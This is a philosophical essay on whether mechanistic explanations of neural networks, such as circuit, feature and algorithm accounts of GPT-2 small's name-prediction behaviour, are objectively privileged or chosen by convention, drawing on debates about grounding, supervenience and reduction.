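# Are Mechanistic Explanations of Neural Networks Objectively Privileged or Chosen by Convention?

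## What a mechanistic explanation is, and what it would mean for one to be privileged

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that tries to explain the behaviour of neural networks by what happens inside them. A neural network is a large mathematical function that developers fit to data through automatic training instead of writing it by hand, so they usually do not know how it works. A mechanistic explanation describes what particular internal parts of the network do and how they produce the output together. Researchers can divide a network into parts in several ways, and different divisions give different explanations of the same behaviour. Researchers and philosophers disagree about whether facts about the network single out one explanation or people choose among several good ones, for a purpose or by convention.

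### Four accounts of one output

GPT-2 small is a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. It takes in text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Suppose the text is "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to". A reader of English would continue with "Mary", and GPT-2 small usually does the same on sentences of this type. At least four explanations of this behavior sound true.

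One account is the arithmetic itself. The network contains over a hundred million weights, which are numbers fixed by training. For each input, it computes another set of numbers, its activations, layer by layer. It does this by multiplying earlier activations by weights, adding up the results and applying simple fixed functions. (A neuron is one of the units that hold an activation.) We could write out every step for this sentence, and "Mary" would have the highest score at the end. Every network has such a trace for every input. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call it the "straightforward explanation" and observe that it amounts to a formal proof that the input yields the output.

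A second account describes a circuit, a subset of the network's components and connections that researchers claim produces the behaviour. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) traced this behaviour to 26 attention heads, components that move information between positions in the text. It sorted the heads into seven classes, including "name-mover" heads, which promote the right name, and "S-inhibition" heads, which suppress the wrong one, the subject of the sentence.

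A third account describes the network in terms of features. A feature is a property of the input that some pattern of internal activity represents and that the network uses. On this account, activity in the middle of the network represents the fact that "John" has occurred twice, and later layers depend on that activity when they raise the score of "Mary". These patterns often don't correspond to single neurons. Many researchers suspect that networks encode features "in superposition", as directions that run across many neurons.

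The fourth account is an algorithm that collects the names, drops any name that occurs twice, and outputs the one that remains. It doesn't refer to heads or layers, and a different network or a person working by hand could carry out the same steps.

There are other options besides these four. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, cites work from the 1990s that described recurrent networks, which read a sentence one word at a time, as finite-state automata, machines that move between a fixed set of states as each word arrives. The GPT-2 case is also an easy one. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) describes a substantial gap between explaining a behaviour in GPT-2 small and explaining reasoning, planning or deception in the largest current systems.

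### How researchers test what a part does

The arithmetic needs no experimental support, but the other three accounts do. An easy first step is to train a small classifier, called a probe, to detect some property from the activations, such as whether a name has occurred twice. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain that information, but the network may not use it.

To find out what information the network uses, researchers intervene by setting an internal variable to a value they choose and letting the rest of the computation run. In ablation, they remove a component's contribution, for example by replacing its output with zero or with its average, and check whether "Mary" still scores higher than "John". In patching, they run the network on a second sentence, in which Mary gives the drink and the right answer is "John", and save the output of one attention head. They then run the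 original sentence again, replacing that head's output with the saved one. If the answer shifts from "Mary" towards "John", the head carries information that affects the choice of name.

Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, separate causal relevance (changing the part changes the behaviour) from causal role (what the part contributes). A head that matters might hold the name itself, mark its position in the sentence, or supply input to another head that does one of these things. When a head is ablated, later components can partly make up for its absence, by an amount that varies with the input, so a small effect does not show that the head did nothing. Hu and colleagues advise researchers to state the operation they think a part performs, then derive which later quantities should change under an intervention and which should not.

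Claims about features must meet a stricter version of the same demand. Ayonrinde and Jaburi adopt three conditions from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding. A network's activity represents "John has occurred twice" only if one can decode that property from the activity, if removing the information harms performance, and if inserting the activity when the network processes a sentence without a repeated "John" causes the predicted error. The last condition is included because a state must be able to misrepresent something to represent anything at all.

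### The realist self-description of the field

Ayonrinde and Jaburi define mechanistic interpretability as the study of explanations that are model-level, ontic, causal-mechanistic and falsifiable. Model-level explanations concern the network itself, not the surrounding software that samples its outputs or gives it tools. Ontic explanations refer to real entities. The claim that the aether pushed a bottle and the bottle pushed a pen off the desk has the right causal form but is not ontic, because there is no aether. Causal-mechanistic explanations go step by step from cause to effect without gaps. "The cube is heavy because it consists of tungsten atoms" is not causal-mechanistic, although tungsten atoms are real. Falsifiable explanations are ones that evidence could show to be wrong.

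The definition rests on what Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the Explanatory View Hypothesis, the claim that trained networks contain implicit explanations of their own behaviour and that researchers can extract and understand them. They coin the term "ur-explanation" for the idealised account of a network's behaviour, on some range of inputs, in terms of the structures it has learned. A researcher's explanation is "explanatorily faithful" to the extent that the intermediate values it gives for each layer match the network's activations at that layer. This is a stricter standard than behavioural faithfulness, which requires only that the outputs agree. A lookup table of sentences and answers could be perfectly faithful in behaviour without matching any of the network's internal activations.

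They also hold that the ur-explanation is unique, which is the claim that matters most for the question of privilege. To support it, they adapt the no-miracles argument for scientific realism, according to which the success of our best theories would be a miracle if those theories were far from the truth. They argue that an explanation is probably close to the ur-explanation if it predicts a network's activations at every layer and those activations also pass the tests for representation. Even if one accepts this, it doesn't follow that two successful explanations must be the same.

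Matching the activations doesn't single out one explanation either, because the straightforward explanation matches them all exactly. Ayonrinde and Jaburi set that explanation aside because it is neither concise nor illuminating, but both qualities depend partly on the reader. They acknowledge that the best explanation depends on the concepts an interpreter starts with and on what the interpreter wants to do with it. Their view therefore combines a unique target with a choice of description that depends on the interpreter's interests, and it is not obvious that the two are compatible.

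In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) want the field to make assumptions of this kind explicit. They challenge what they call the "One True Decomposition", the idea that a network has a single natural division into parts, whatever one is trying to explain. This assumption affects how researchers interpret their results. For example, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that researchers train to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few items from a large learned dictionary. Depending on the experimenter's settings, the dictionary may contain several fine items instead of one broad one. A researcher who believes in a true decomposition will see this variation as a defect in the tool. Williams and colleagues think it may not be a defect, since coarse and fine divisions can each be useful.

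### Four meanings of "privileged"

An explanation is privileged if facts about the network, and not the interests of the person asking, make it better than its rivals. "Better" can mean at least four things.

- **Truth.** The explanation is true and its rivals are false.
- **Fundamentality.** The rivals hold because this one holds, and not the reverse. (Philosophers call this kind of non-causal dependence grounding.)
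- **Unique fit.** Among the explanations that researchers are willing to consider, this one alone fits all the evidence.
- **Usefulness.** The explanation serves some purpose best. Interests enter here by definition, so usefulness is privilege only in a weak sense, but once someone has fixed the purpose, facts about the network decide what serves it.

The GPT-2 example shows that the most fundamental account need not be the most useful for prediction. If any of the four accounts is the most fundamental, it is presumably the arithmetic. Yet reading the whole arithmetic trace for one sentence hardly helps a person predict what the network will do when the names are Alice and Tom. The three-step algorithm fits on one line and gives a prediction immediately.

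The algorithm is useful but not strictly true. In *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), a study of the same task, GPT-2 small produced the expected token on 79.7% of prompts. On the rest, the algorithm's answer differs from the network's, while the arithmetic gives the network's actual output on every prompt. The algorithm is therefore false as a claim about all such prompts. A realist can reasonably limit the claim to the prompts where it holds, or add another mechanism that interferes on the others, but either change replaces the original explanation with a different one.

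An explanation can also be true without being the only one that fits. Suppose two groups of heads both carry the right name forward, and either would be enough alone. Then "this group suffices" is true of each. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) calls this overdetermination and argues that it is prevalent in neural networks, which have many redundant pathways. Exhaustive searches of very small networks have found many incompatible explanations of one behaviour.

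The reverse can also happen when a researcher compares three candidate algorithms and finds that one fits clearly better than the others but still fits badly, because the right algorithm was not among them. The dead salmon in the title comes from a 2009 demonstration in which a standard brain-scan analysis found responses to human emotion in a dead fish. Similarly, several interpretability methods return plausible explanations even for networks with random weights, which have learned nothing.

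An argument for privilege in one of these senses therefore does not by itself support privilege in another. For example, a proof that the weights fix everything else would not show that an explanation in terms of weights is the only true one, or the best one to have.

### Why two explanations can both look adequate

When two explanations of one behaviour both survive the tests so far, there are four possible reasons, and they call for different responses.

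**They answer different questions.** Someone may ask why the network said "Mary" rather than "John", which components produced that output, or why training produced those components. The answers can all be correct, so they need not compete. People go wrong when they use the answer to one question as the answer to another. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes an example, the sceptical view that language models must rely on superficial patterns because developers train them only to predict the next token. This view draws a conclusion about how the trained network works from a premise about what training rewards, which leaves that question open.

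**They are notational variants.** The descriptions differ in wording or coordinates and say the same thing about the network. Take a layer's activations as a list of numbers h, which the next step reads by multiplying them by a matrix of weights W. Rotate the coordinates with a matrix R and undo the rotation in the weights, and the result is unchanged:

W h = (W R⁻¹)(R h)

Every intervention in the old coordinates has an exact counterpart in the new ones, so no experiment could favour either. But many networks apply a fixed non-linear function to each neuron separately, and the choice of coordinates is less free at those points because the function acts along the neurons' own axes rather than rotated ones.

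**The evidence underdetermines the choice.** One explanation is right, but nobody has yet collected the evidence that would show which. Two proposed circuits might fit every ablation result so far but imply different results for a patching experiment that no one has run. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* notes that dropping tests can never narrow the choice, because at least as many explanations fit a smaller set of tests perfectly.

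**There is no fact about which explanation is right.** Philosophers call this indeterminacy. Suppose an output switches on whenever part A or part B is on, and A and B both copy the same input. Then A alone and B alone tie for the smallest set of intermediate parts that is enough to produce the output. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a minimal example of this type, in which a symmetry of the model swaps the two smallest explanations. A preference for simplicity cannot break the tie, because the two are equally simple. The indeterminacy comes from asking for a single smallest set. It is still a fact that the whole arrangement contains two redundant copies.

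Underdetermination and indeterminacy are hard to tell apart in most sciences, because some evidence always stays out of reach. In a neural network, however, researchers can inspect every weight and activation and intervene anywhere with great precision. If two explanations would remain tied after every possible intervention, it is hard to attribute the tie to missing evidence. A realist who does so has to say what further fact would settle the matter, perhaps the network's training history. But a large network allows far more interventions than anyone could run, so many of the ties researchers find in practice may be ordinary underdetermination.

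A choice between explanations is conventional when they are equally adequate and nothing in the network makes one better than another. Only notational variants and indeterminacy allow such a choice. When explanations answer different questions, people can choose the question, but the network determines which answers are correct. When the evidence is incomplete, choosing an explanation means guessing which one is correct, and later experiments may show that the guess was wrong.

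### The positions

Realism about the implemented algorithm holds that a network carries out one particular computation and that a correct explanation describes it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi represent this view here because they claim that ur-explanations are unique. A realist thinks that GPT-2 small either does or does not "collect the names, drop the repeated one" on these sentences, regardless of who is asking.

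*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* defends objectivity relative to a stated question. A researcher first declares three things: a set of questions about the network with a weight for each, a class of admissible explanations, and a measure D of how wrong an answer is. Each explanation e then has an expected error,

L(e) = average over questions q of D(the network's answer to q, e's answer to q),

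and the best explanation is the one with the lowest L. If exactly one explanation achieves the minimum, up to symmetries declared acceptable in advance, the task is identifiable. There is no single correct explanation of a network on this view, and yet once the three choices are in place the rest is "an objective inference problem". The paper presents this as compatible with realism, since a realist who hopes to find the true algorithm also needs evidence that singles it out. A critic can reply that the freedom has only moved into the three choices. The paper concedes that a researcher could choose them so that a favoured explanation wins, and it asks that the choices be open to readers' inspection.

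Pragmatists judge explanations by what people can do with them. Williams and colleagues would judge decompositions by how well they support causal understanding, prediction and intervention, with different decompositions for different aims. Some explanations are still better than others on this view. Kästner and Crook, in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, say that the elements worth knowing about are robust patterns that underlie a system's behaviour and also bear on someone's goals, so interests select among patterns that already exist. They cite CLIP, a model that matches images with text. When researchers stuck a label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as a phone. Other researchers who wanted to predict such failures could do so once they knew that CLIP contains neurons that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name.

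Conventionalists think that nothing about a network settles the choice between adequate explanations of it, and that people keep to one because it is easier to use or helps them coordinate. The classic model is Henri Poincaré's view of geometry at the start of the twentieth century. He held that no experiment could force physicists to give up Euclidean geometry, because they could always adjust their physical laws instead, so the choice was one of convenience. Almost everyone would agree that the numbering of neurons and the coordinates in the rotation example are conventional. To extend the claim to circuits, features or algorithms, a conventionalist must also show that the competing explanations are the same explanation in different notation, or that no fact decides between them.

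## Whether the lower-level account is more fundamental, and whether that matters

The arithmetic is presumably the most fundamental of the four accounts of GPT-2 small's output "Mary". If that also makes it the best explanation, then circuits, features and algorithms are only abbreviations, which people need because they cannot read a hundred million numbers. Whether it does depends on what "more fundamental" means and why being more fundamental should make an explanation better.

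### What "more fundamental" means

Dasgupta (2017), in *Constitutive Explanation*, points out that the question "Why is there a table here?" can have two correct answers: someone put it there yesterday, or there are pieces of wood here arranged table-wise. The first gives a cause, and the second identifies what makes the present situation one that contains a table. The non-causal "because" in the second answer expresses grounding. Kment (2014), in *Modality and Explanatory Reasoning*, gives the example of a particle that is a hydrogen atom because it consists of one proton and one electron in a certain configuration. Its being a hydrogen atom does not explain why the proton and electron are in that configuration. One set of facts is more fundamental than another when it grounds the other in this one-way sense. Berker (2015) separates grounding from supervenience, where one set of facts cannot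 differ without a difference in another. Unlike grounding, supervenience can hold in both directions between two sets of facts.

Philosophers disagree about what sort of thing grounding is. Kit Fine, whose work revived the notion, holds that it can be expressed with just a word that joins sentences, like "because". Schaffer (2010), in *Monism*, treats priority as a relation in the world that can hold between things of any category. For example, Socrates exists if and only if the set containing only him exists, but the set depends on him. Schaffer assumes that nothing depends on itself, that two things never depend on each other, that dependence passes along chains, and that every chain ends somewhere. In his view, a list of everything that exists would miss part of reality if it left out what depends on what.

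Theodore Sider starts from vocabulary instead. Some terms match the world's own divisions better than others ("electron" does better than "thing within a mile of Paris"), and he calls the terms that match perfectly "structural". For Sider, a fact is fundamental if one can state it in structural terms alone. Karen Bennett starts from a family of "building" relations, which includes parts composing a whole, members forming a set, and a mechanism realising a function. For her, a thing is more fundamental than whatever it helps to build. The vocabulary of building overlaps with that of ground. In *Ground*, Raven (2015) describes ground as the relation that structures explanations of how some phenomena are "built" from others.

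Different notions of fundamentality lead to different questions about a network. A follower of Fine or Schaffer would ask whether an attention head suppresses "John" because of the numbers in its weight matrices. Sider would ask whether "weight" is a better term than "feature" for describing the world. Neither term belongs to basic physics, so neither is perfectly structural. Bennett would ask how one thing makes up another. The relation between a circuit and the network it is part of differs from the relation between an algorithm and the network that carries it out.

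### How much one has to believe about grounding

Some philosophers doubt that there are any grounding relations. Norton (2017), in *On the dispensability of grounding*, argues that human psychology can explain why people feel that some things are more fundamental than others, so there is no need to posit grounding. He gives the analogy of a visitor to Mumbai who sees a holy man levitating and comes to believe in psychokinetic powers. Once the visitor finds an electromagnet under the carpet, he no longer needs those powers to explain the levitation. Norton directs this argument at the type of relation Schaffer believes in, and he exempts Fine's connective.

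Dasgupta thinks that grounding stays useful even if one gives up most of what philosophers have claimed for it. One can deny that "because" tracks any special relation, or that it resists analysis in other terms. One can even hold that the truth of a grounding claim depends on people's interests, so that two cultures could give conflicting constitutive explanations without either being wrong. Dasgupta does not argue for this last view, but he argues that grounding would still mark out important questions if it were true. He compares grounding to prudence. What is prudent for a person depends on that person's interests, yet it can be hard to work out and very important to get right.

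However, interests could affect "because" claims in two ways. They could fix what the word "because" means, as human taste might fix which physical property "beautiful" refers to, while leaving it an objective matter whether a given thing has that property. Or they could help determine whether a particular "because" claim is true, which is the view Dasgupta calls "anti-realism". If this second view is correct, facts about the network alone do not privilege an explanation whose rank depends on grounding. An argument from grounding to privilege therefore needs a more objective notion of grounding than the least objective one Dasgupta would accept, although it may not need one as objective as Schaffer's.

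### The argument for the weights

With an objective notion of grounding, one can state the tempting thought as an argument:

1. Facts about a network's weights ground the facts about its circuits and features.
2. Facts that ground other facts are more fundamental than they are.
3. An explanation in more fundamental terms is privileged over an explanation in less fundamental terms.

Therefore the weight-level explanation is privileged over explanations in terms of circuits and features.

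Premise 2 is close to a definition, and someone who accepts grounding has little reason to reject it. The other two premises are more doubtful.

### What the weights ground

Premise 1 is plausible for circuits. If a head copies whichever name it attends to, it does so because of what its matrices do to the activations that carry names. But the base must include the wiring and the inputs as well as the weights, because the same weights connected in a different order would compute something else, and a circuit claim concerns behaviour on some range of inputs. This is normal in science. Lugg, in *Putnam on reductionism*, notes that the pressure of a gas does not follow from its molecules alone, because it also depends on facts about the container, and few people conclude that pressure is irreducible.

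Feature claims are harder to fit in, because what a network's activity represents may depend on things outside the network. Dasgupta observes that a piece of paper is a dollar bill because the US Treasury made it, and that a perfect physical duplicate made elsewhere would be a forgery. Sober (1999), in *The Multiple Realizability Argument against Reductionism*, allows for a similar dependence in psychology. On some theories, what a person believes depends partly on their surroundings, and he advises reductionists not to deny this. Suppose a random-number generator happened to produce exactly GPT-2 small's weights. We can leave the network's history out of the base if this copy's activity would represent just what GPT-2 small's does, but we must add it if the activity would represent nothing because the copy was never trained on text.

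The term "weight level" is also ambiguous. It could mean the hardware (the voltages in a particular chip), the stored numbers with their limited precision, or the computation graph, which is the abstract plan of which quantities the network multiplies and adds. These are not equivalent. Computers round after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different sum, and two chips that run the same stored file may produce results that differ in the last digits.

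If a more fundamental explanation is always better, the weight-level account is not the best one, because voltages ground the stored numbers and particle physics grounds the voltages. By premise 3, the privileged explanation of "Mary" would be in terms of particles, and the weight-level account would be another abbreviation. A defender can accept this and claim only that weights outrank circuits, or can reply that a network is a mathematical object that many machines can run, so transistors are not part of it.

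The problem with the second option is that the reason for ignoring the chip also applies to the weights. Different chips can run the same network, and different sets of weights can carry out the same algorithm. Philosophers call this multiple realizability. As Sober describes it, a thing has a higher-level property solely because it has one of several lower-level properties, and the higher-level property alone isn't enough to tell which. Someone who wants to stop at the weights therefore needs a reason to ignore the chip that doesn't also justify ignoring the weights. The best candidate is exactness. A chip that correctly runs GPT-2 small reproduces the network's arithmetic up to rounding, whereas the three-step name algorithm gives the wrong output on some prompts.

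### What is conventional in the weights

Part of the weight description is itself a matter of convention, at least for someone who wants to explain outputs. Many networks use a function called ReLU, which returns its input if the input is positive and returns zero otherwise. Consider two networks with one input x and a single neuron. Network A multiplies x by 2, applies ReLU and multiplies the result by 3. Network B multiplies x by 6, applies ReLU and multiplies the result by 1. They compute the same function:

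3·ReLU(2x) = 1·ReLU(6x)

When x is 5, both give 30, and when x is negative, both give 0. More generally, for any positive number c,

a·ReLU(bx) = (a/c)·ReLU(cbx)

Every hidden neuron in an ordinary ReLU network has a free scale of this type. (If the neuron adds a constant before applying ReLU, the constant must scale too.) One can also renumber the neurons in a layer, and ten neurons have 3,628,800 possible orders.

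We therefore learn little about the function from the statement "the incoming weight is 2" unless we also know the outgoing weight. This neuron's output is zero for negative inputs and rises with a slope of 6 for positive ones, but the function doesn't determine how the 6 is split between the two weights. The split into 2 and 3 is like the length of an inch, Sider's example of a conventional choice. As Dasgupta reports the example, people wanted a unit for short distances and arbitrarily picked one, though any length from about one to three inches would have served.

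The difference between A and B still matters for some purposes. Suppose we train both further with gradient descent, which changes each weight in proportion to its effect on the error. One small step on the same positive input changes the slope ab by an amount proportional to a² + b², which is 13 for A and 37 for B, so B's slope changes almost three times as fast. Choosing weights of 2 and 3 over 6 and 1 is therefore conventional in an explanation of what the networks output now, but not in an explanation of how they learn.

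This doesn't refute premise 1, because A's slope is still 6 in virtue of its weights being 2 and 3. But a circuit description can leave out the arbitrary split of 6 into two weights, so in this case the less fundamental account contains less that is conventional. For example, "This neuron passes on positive inputs, multiplied by 6" is true of both networks.

GPT-2 small uses a smooth relative of ReLU, for which the rescaling is not exact, but it has similar freedom elsewhere. Each attention head scores how relevant one position in the text is to another by using the product of two weight matrices, Q and K. One can put any invertible matrix M and its inverse between them without changing any score:

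Q Kᵀ = (Q M)(M⁻¹ Kᵀ)

The product of Q and K is a fact about what the head does, while their individual entries partly depend on which of many equivalent pairs training happened to produce.

This freedom is limited, because a rotation does not cancel out across a function that acts on each neuron separately. Suppose two neurons receive the values (1, −1). ReLU turns these into (1, 0). Rotating the original values by 45 degrees instead gives (√2, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1) rather than (1, 0). Only reordering and positive rescaling can be undone after ReLU without changing the result. Researchers say that such a layer has a "privileged basis", meaning that its design favours the neurons' own axes over rotated ones. This does not guarantee that any single neuron corresponds to a feature, but it does mean that the division into neurons is more than a choice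 of notation.

Other parts of the same network lack a privileged basis. Like most language models, GPT-2 small is a transformer. For each token, it keeps a running list of 768 numbers called the residual stream. Attention heads and layers of neurons read from this list by multiplying it by a matrix, then add their results back to it. One can rotate the whole list, adjust every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, and get the same outputs, provided one first deals with a normalisation step that subtracts the list's average, divides by its spread and rescales each entry. The subtraction and rescaling can be absorbed into neighbouring matrices, and the remaining division does not depend on the choice of axes. Training may still leave traces along the stored axes, because common training methods adjust each number separately. A claim about entry 300 of the residual stream may therefore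 depend on an arbitrary choice of coordinates in a way that a claim about neuron 300 in a particular layer does not.

A defender of premise 1 can respond by restricting the base to what these changes preserve, such as the products of matrices and the neuron axes up to order and scale. This seems reasonable, but the resulting base is already more abstract than the stored numbers, and finding it takes some analysis of the network.

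### The peg and the board

Premise 3 faces a well-known counterexample from the philosopher Hilary Putnam. In Sober's version, a board has a round hole one inch across and a square hole one inch on each side. A 15/16-inch cubical peg goes through the square hole but not the round one, because the diagonal of its face is about 1.33 inches. Putnam held that the dimensions of the peg and holes and the rigidity of the materials explain this. The peg's shape and rigidity are grounded in its particles, and one could perhaps deduce from a full description of those particles that the peg will not fit through the round hole. Putnam denied that such a deduction would be an explanation. According to Lugg, Putnam's reason in 1973 was that an explanation must bring out the relevant features of a situation and not bury them in irrelevant information.

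Robertson and Wilson (2024), in *Levels of Explanation*, describe it as orthodoxy that the best explanations need not be at the fundamental level. Philosophers who favour higher-level explanations have called them deeper, more abstract, better proportioned to what they explain, and easier to compute with. Only ease of computation clearly depends on the abilities of the person using the explanation.

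A reductionist can reply that the particle-level explanation works perfectly well and is only less convenient for us. Sober contrasts it with an explanation that does fail, that the peg goes through the square hole because it is green. The peg's colour plays no part in causing the result, whereas an account of the particles' positions does describe the causes, though in more detail than we wanted. Similarly, a smoker may not care about the chemistry of smoke, but the carcinogens in it explain why smoking causes cancer, even if different cigarettes contain different ones. Lugg suggests that Putnam's argument shows only that moving to the particle level can lose a "revealing" explanation, not that it loses explanation altogether.

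A reductionist can also make the reply using Dasgupta's distinction between full and pragmatic explanations. A visitor who asks what rules a casual soccer game follows wants to know about offside. The rules also forbid kicking other players in the face, but giving that as the answer would be a joke. The reductionist can similarly say that the weights give the full explanation of "Mary" and that a circuit is the part of that explanation that suits a human listener.

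The reply is right that a long explanation can burden the reader and still explain. But Putnam had another reason, which does not depend on the reader. He thought that a more general explanation is objectively better, and he agreed with Alan Garfinkel that a good explanation holds up under small changes to its assumptions. If we replace the wooden peg with a steel one of the same size, the geometrical explanation still applies, but the particle explanation has to be redone. It is a fact about the pegs that the result survives the replacement. Sober grants, for the sake of argument, that higher-level laws are more general, but he answers that scientists also look for laws about the particles, so the aim of finding laws does not favour the higher level.

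Higher-level explanations of networks are in a weaker position than the geometric explanation of the peg. A rigid square peg of that size never goes through the round hole, but the name algorithm has exceptions, which the weights also account for. The algorithm covers new names and other networks, though less accurately. It is hard to see what fact about the network could determine how much accuracy to give up for how much generality.

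Premise 3 is therefore trivially true if "privileged" means "more fundamental", but then the conclusion adds nothing to premises 1 and 2. If it means "better as an explanation", the peg is a counterexample unless completeness matters more than generality, which a defender would have to argue separately. The priority of the weights still matters as a constraint, because a circuit claim that conflicts with what the weights compute is false, however useful it may be.

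### Whether the whole comes first

So far we have assumed that small things ground large ones. Schaffer defends the opposite order for the universe as a whole, a view called priority monism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Monism* (2007) distinguishes it from existence monism, on which there is exactly one concrete object. A priority monist accepts that planets and pebbles exist but thinks they depend on the cosmos, the only basic object. As O'Conaill and Tahko (2012) summarise one of Schaffer's arguments in *On the Common Sense Argument for Monism*, common sense regards ordinary objects as arbitrary portions of the cosmos, and arbitrary portions depend for their existence on the whole. For example, we get semicircles by drawing a line through an existing circle. Schaffer adds that the order varies from case to case. A heap seems to depend on its grains, but a syllable or an organism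 seems to come before its parts, since the parts are what they are because of their place in it.

In some ways a trained network is more like an organism than a heap. Training adjusts the weights together to reduce errors in the final output. The label "name-mover" describes a head by what earlier components supply to it and how its output affects the final scores. If someone copied the head's matrices unchanged into a different network, they might not move any names, so the head's role depends on the rest of the network in a way that its weights do not. People who disagree about whether the parts or the whole come first may therefore be talking about different facts, some about weights and others about roles.

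Schaffer's two main positive arguments do not carry over to networks. The first is that quantum entanglement gives us reason to treat the cosmos as an irreducible whole, but a network's weights and wiring fix everything it computes. The second is that matter could have no smallest parts, but a network can't be divided further than its individual weights.

Schaffer's conditions on basic objects are more useful here. Basic objects must together cover the whole, because otherwise some portion would have no basis. They must also not overlap, because they should be able to vary independently. A whole network meets both conditions. Individual weights, connected by the wiring, seem to meet them too, since any combination of values makes a possible network. Circuits do not meet the second, because they can overlap. If two behaviours use the same head, nobody can change that head in one circuit without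 changing it in the other. Circuits can still exist and explain behaviour, but they cannot all be basic, whether priority runs from the parts to the whole or from the whole to the parts.

Someone might instead treat the network's function, the overall relation between its inputs and outputs, as basic. Schaffer requires that duplicating the basic objects and their relations should duplicate everything else. The whole network meets this requirement, but its function does not, because different mechanisms can compute the same function. Networks A and B share a function but have different weights, and a large enough lookup table could share GPT-2 small's function without containing any attention heads. A person who treats the function as basic therefore cannot ground the facts about circuits in it, and must either accept those facts as basic too or ground them in something else.

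If the whole network is more fundamental than its parts, a circuit may be like a semicircle within a circle, a real part whose boundary someone drew for some purpose. Claims about circuits would then be conditional on the rest of the network running as usual. A researcher who ran the circuit alone would be studying a different system, and the attention head that moved names in the full network might not do so in isolation.

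It does not follow that every boundary inside a network is arbitrary. In *Monism*, Baron and Tallant (2016) argue against Schaffer by appealing to "island universes", parts of reality with no connection to each other in space or time. It is easy to build something similar by storing two unrelated networks in one file and setting every weight between them to zero. The two do not form a unified whole, and the boundary between them is not a matter of convention. The parts of a real language model depend on one another to varying degrees, which researchers can measure, so some boundaries may be much less arbitrary than others.

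Even a complete set of such measurements might not show which is more fundamental, the whole network or its weights and wiring. Duplicating either one also duplicates the other, so the fact that one determines the other is not enough to settle the question.

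## Modal tests of which explanation is more fundamental

Philosophers often use modal tests, which concern what could or would have been different, to work out which of two sets of facts is more fundamental. Three of these tests apply easily to neural networks. To test for supervenience, philosophers ask whether one set of facts could differ while another stays the same. To test for independence, they ask whether one thing could exist without another. In a counterfactual test, they ask what would have happened to one thing if something else had changed. Supervenience and independence cannot prove on their own which facts are more fundamental. Counterfactual tests are better for checking whether a proposed circuit or algorithm is correct than for deciding whether it is more fundamental than the weights.

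### Supervenience

A supervenes on B if two things cannot differ in A without differing in B. One possible test counts B as more fundamental than A if A supervenes on B but B does not supervene on A.

Two networks with the same weights, wiring and inputs compute the same activations and respond in the same way to every intervention, so they cannot differ in facts about their circuits, such as which heads copy names. But the neuron does the same job in the ReLU network with weights of 2 and 3 as in the one with weights of 6 and 1, so networks with the same circuits can have different weights. By this test, weights are more fundamental than circuits.

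The test has to demand that B does not supervene on A because supervenience can run both ways. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience* (2005) gives the example of perfect spheres. A sphere's volume V fixes its surface area S, and the area fixes the volume:

S = (36π)^(1/3) · V^(2/3)

Two spheres that differ in volume must also differ in surface area, and vice versa, but this is no reason to think that either property is more fundamental than the other.

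SAEs produce a similar case inside a network. An SAE turns a list of activations h into a list of feature strengths f. Decoding f gives back h only approximately, which leaves an error e:

h = decode(f) + e

For a given SAE, the neuron values h determine both the feature strengths f and the reconstruction error e, while f and e together determine h. One researcher might think the neurons have these values because these features are present, while another might think the feature strengths only summarize the neurons' values. The supervenience test cannot show which of them is right, because both accept that h cannot change without a change in f or e, and that neither f nor e can change without a change in h.

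Even one-way supervenience doesn't guarantee priority. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience in Ethics* notes that giving the one-way relation its own name would not make it a relation of dependence. For example, everything is identical to itself, so no two things can differ in whether they are self-identical. Being self-identical therefore supervenes on being an antique, but not the reverse. By the one-way test, whether an object is an antique would be more fundamental than its being self-identical.

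Similar cases are easy to build for networks. The last step of GPT-2 small rescales its scores so that the probabilities of all tokens add up to one. Networks that end in this step cannot differ in this property, so among them it supervenes on the name of the file that stores the weights. The file name does not supervene on the property, since two such networks can have different file names. Yet the file name does not explain why the probabilities add up to one.

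The word "cannot" in the definition can also have a stronger or weaker meaning. In metals, electrical and thermal conductivity go together because of a law of physics, and many philosophers think that law could have been different. Suppose that every language model anyone has trained on English contains a feature for repeated names whenever it contains a name-moving circuit. That pattern might be due to training. If someone could set the weights by hand to get the circuit without the feature, the pattern would be evidence of how training usually goes, but it would not show that the circuit makes the feature present.

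### Independence

In *Essence and Modality*, Fine traces another modal idea of priority to Aristotle, who took it from Plato. On this idea, X is prior to Y if X could exist without Y but Y could not exist without X.

The independence test works well for a circuit and its heads. Each head could exist in a network that doesn't move names, but the circuit could not exist without its heads. The results are stranger for algorithms. A person with a pencil could carry out the name algorithm, so the algorithm could exist without GPT-2 small's weights. But if GPT-2 small carries out the algorithm on some range of sentences, then its weights, wired up and running on those sentences, could not exist without the algorithm. The algorithm is therefore prior to the weights by the independence test, whereas the weights are more fundamental by the supervenience test. Both results arise because different sets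 of weights can carry out the same algorithm.

Someone who thinks the weights are more fundamental can reply that Aristotle's test should compare particular things rather than kinds. This particular run of the algorithm could not have happened without this network, but the network would still have existed if nobody had given it the sentence, so the network is more fundamental, as expected. However, when people say that two networks use the same algorithm, they are talking about a kind of process that both share, so a defender of this reply needs a reason to exclude kinds from the test.

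The independence test has a problem even when applied to particular things, as in Schaffer's example of Socrates and the set that contains only him. On the standard view of sets, neither could exist without the other, so the test can't show which is more fundamental, although the set seems to depend on Socrates.

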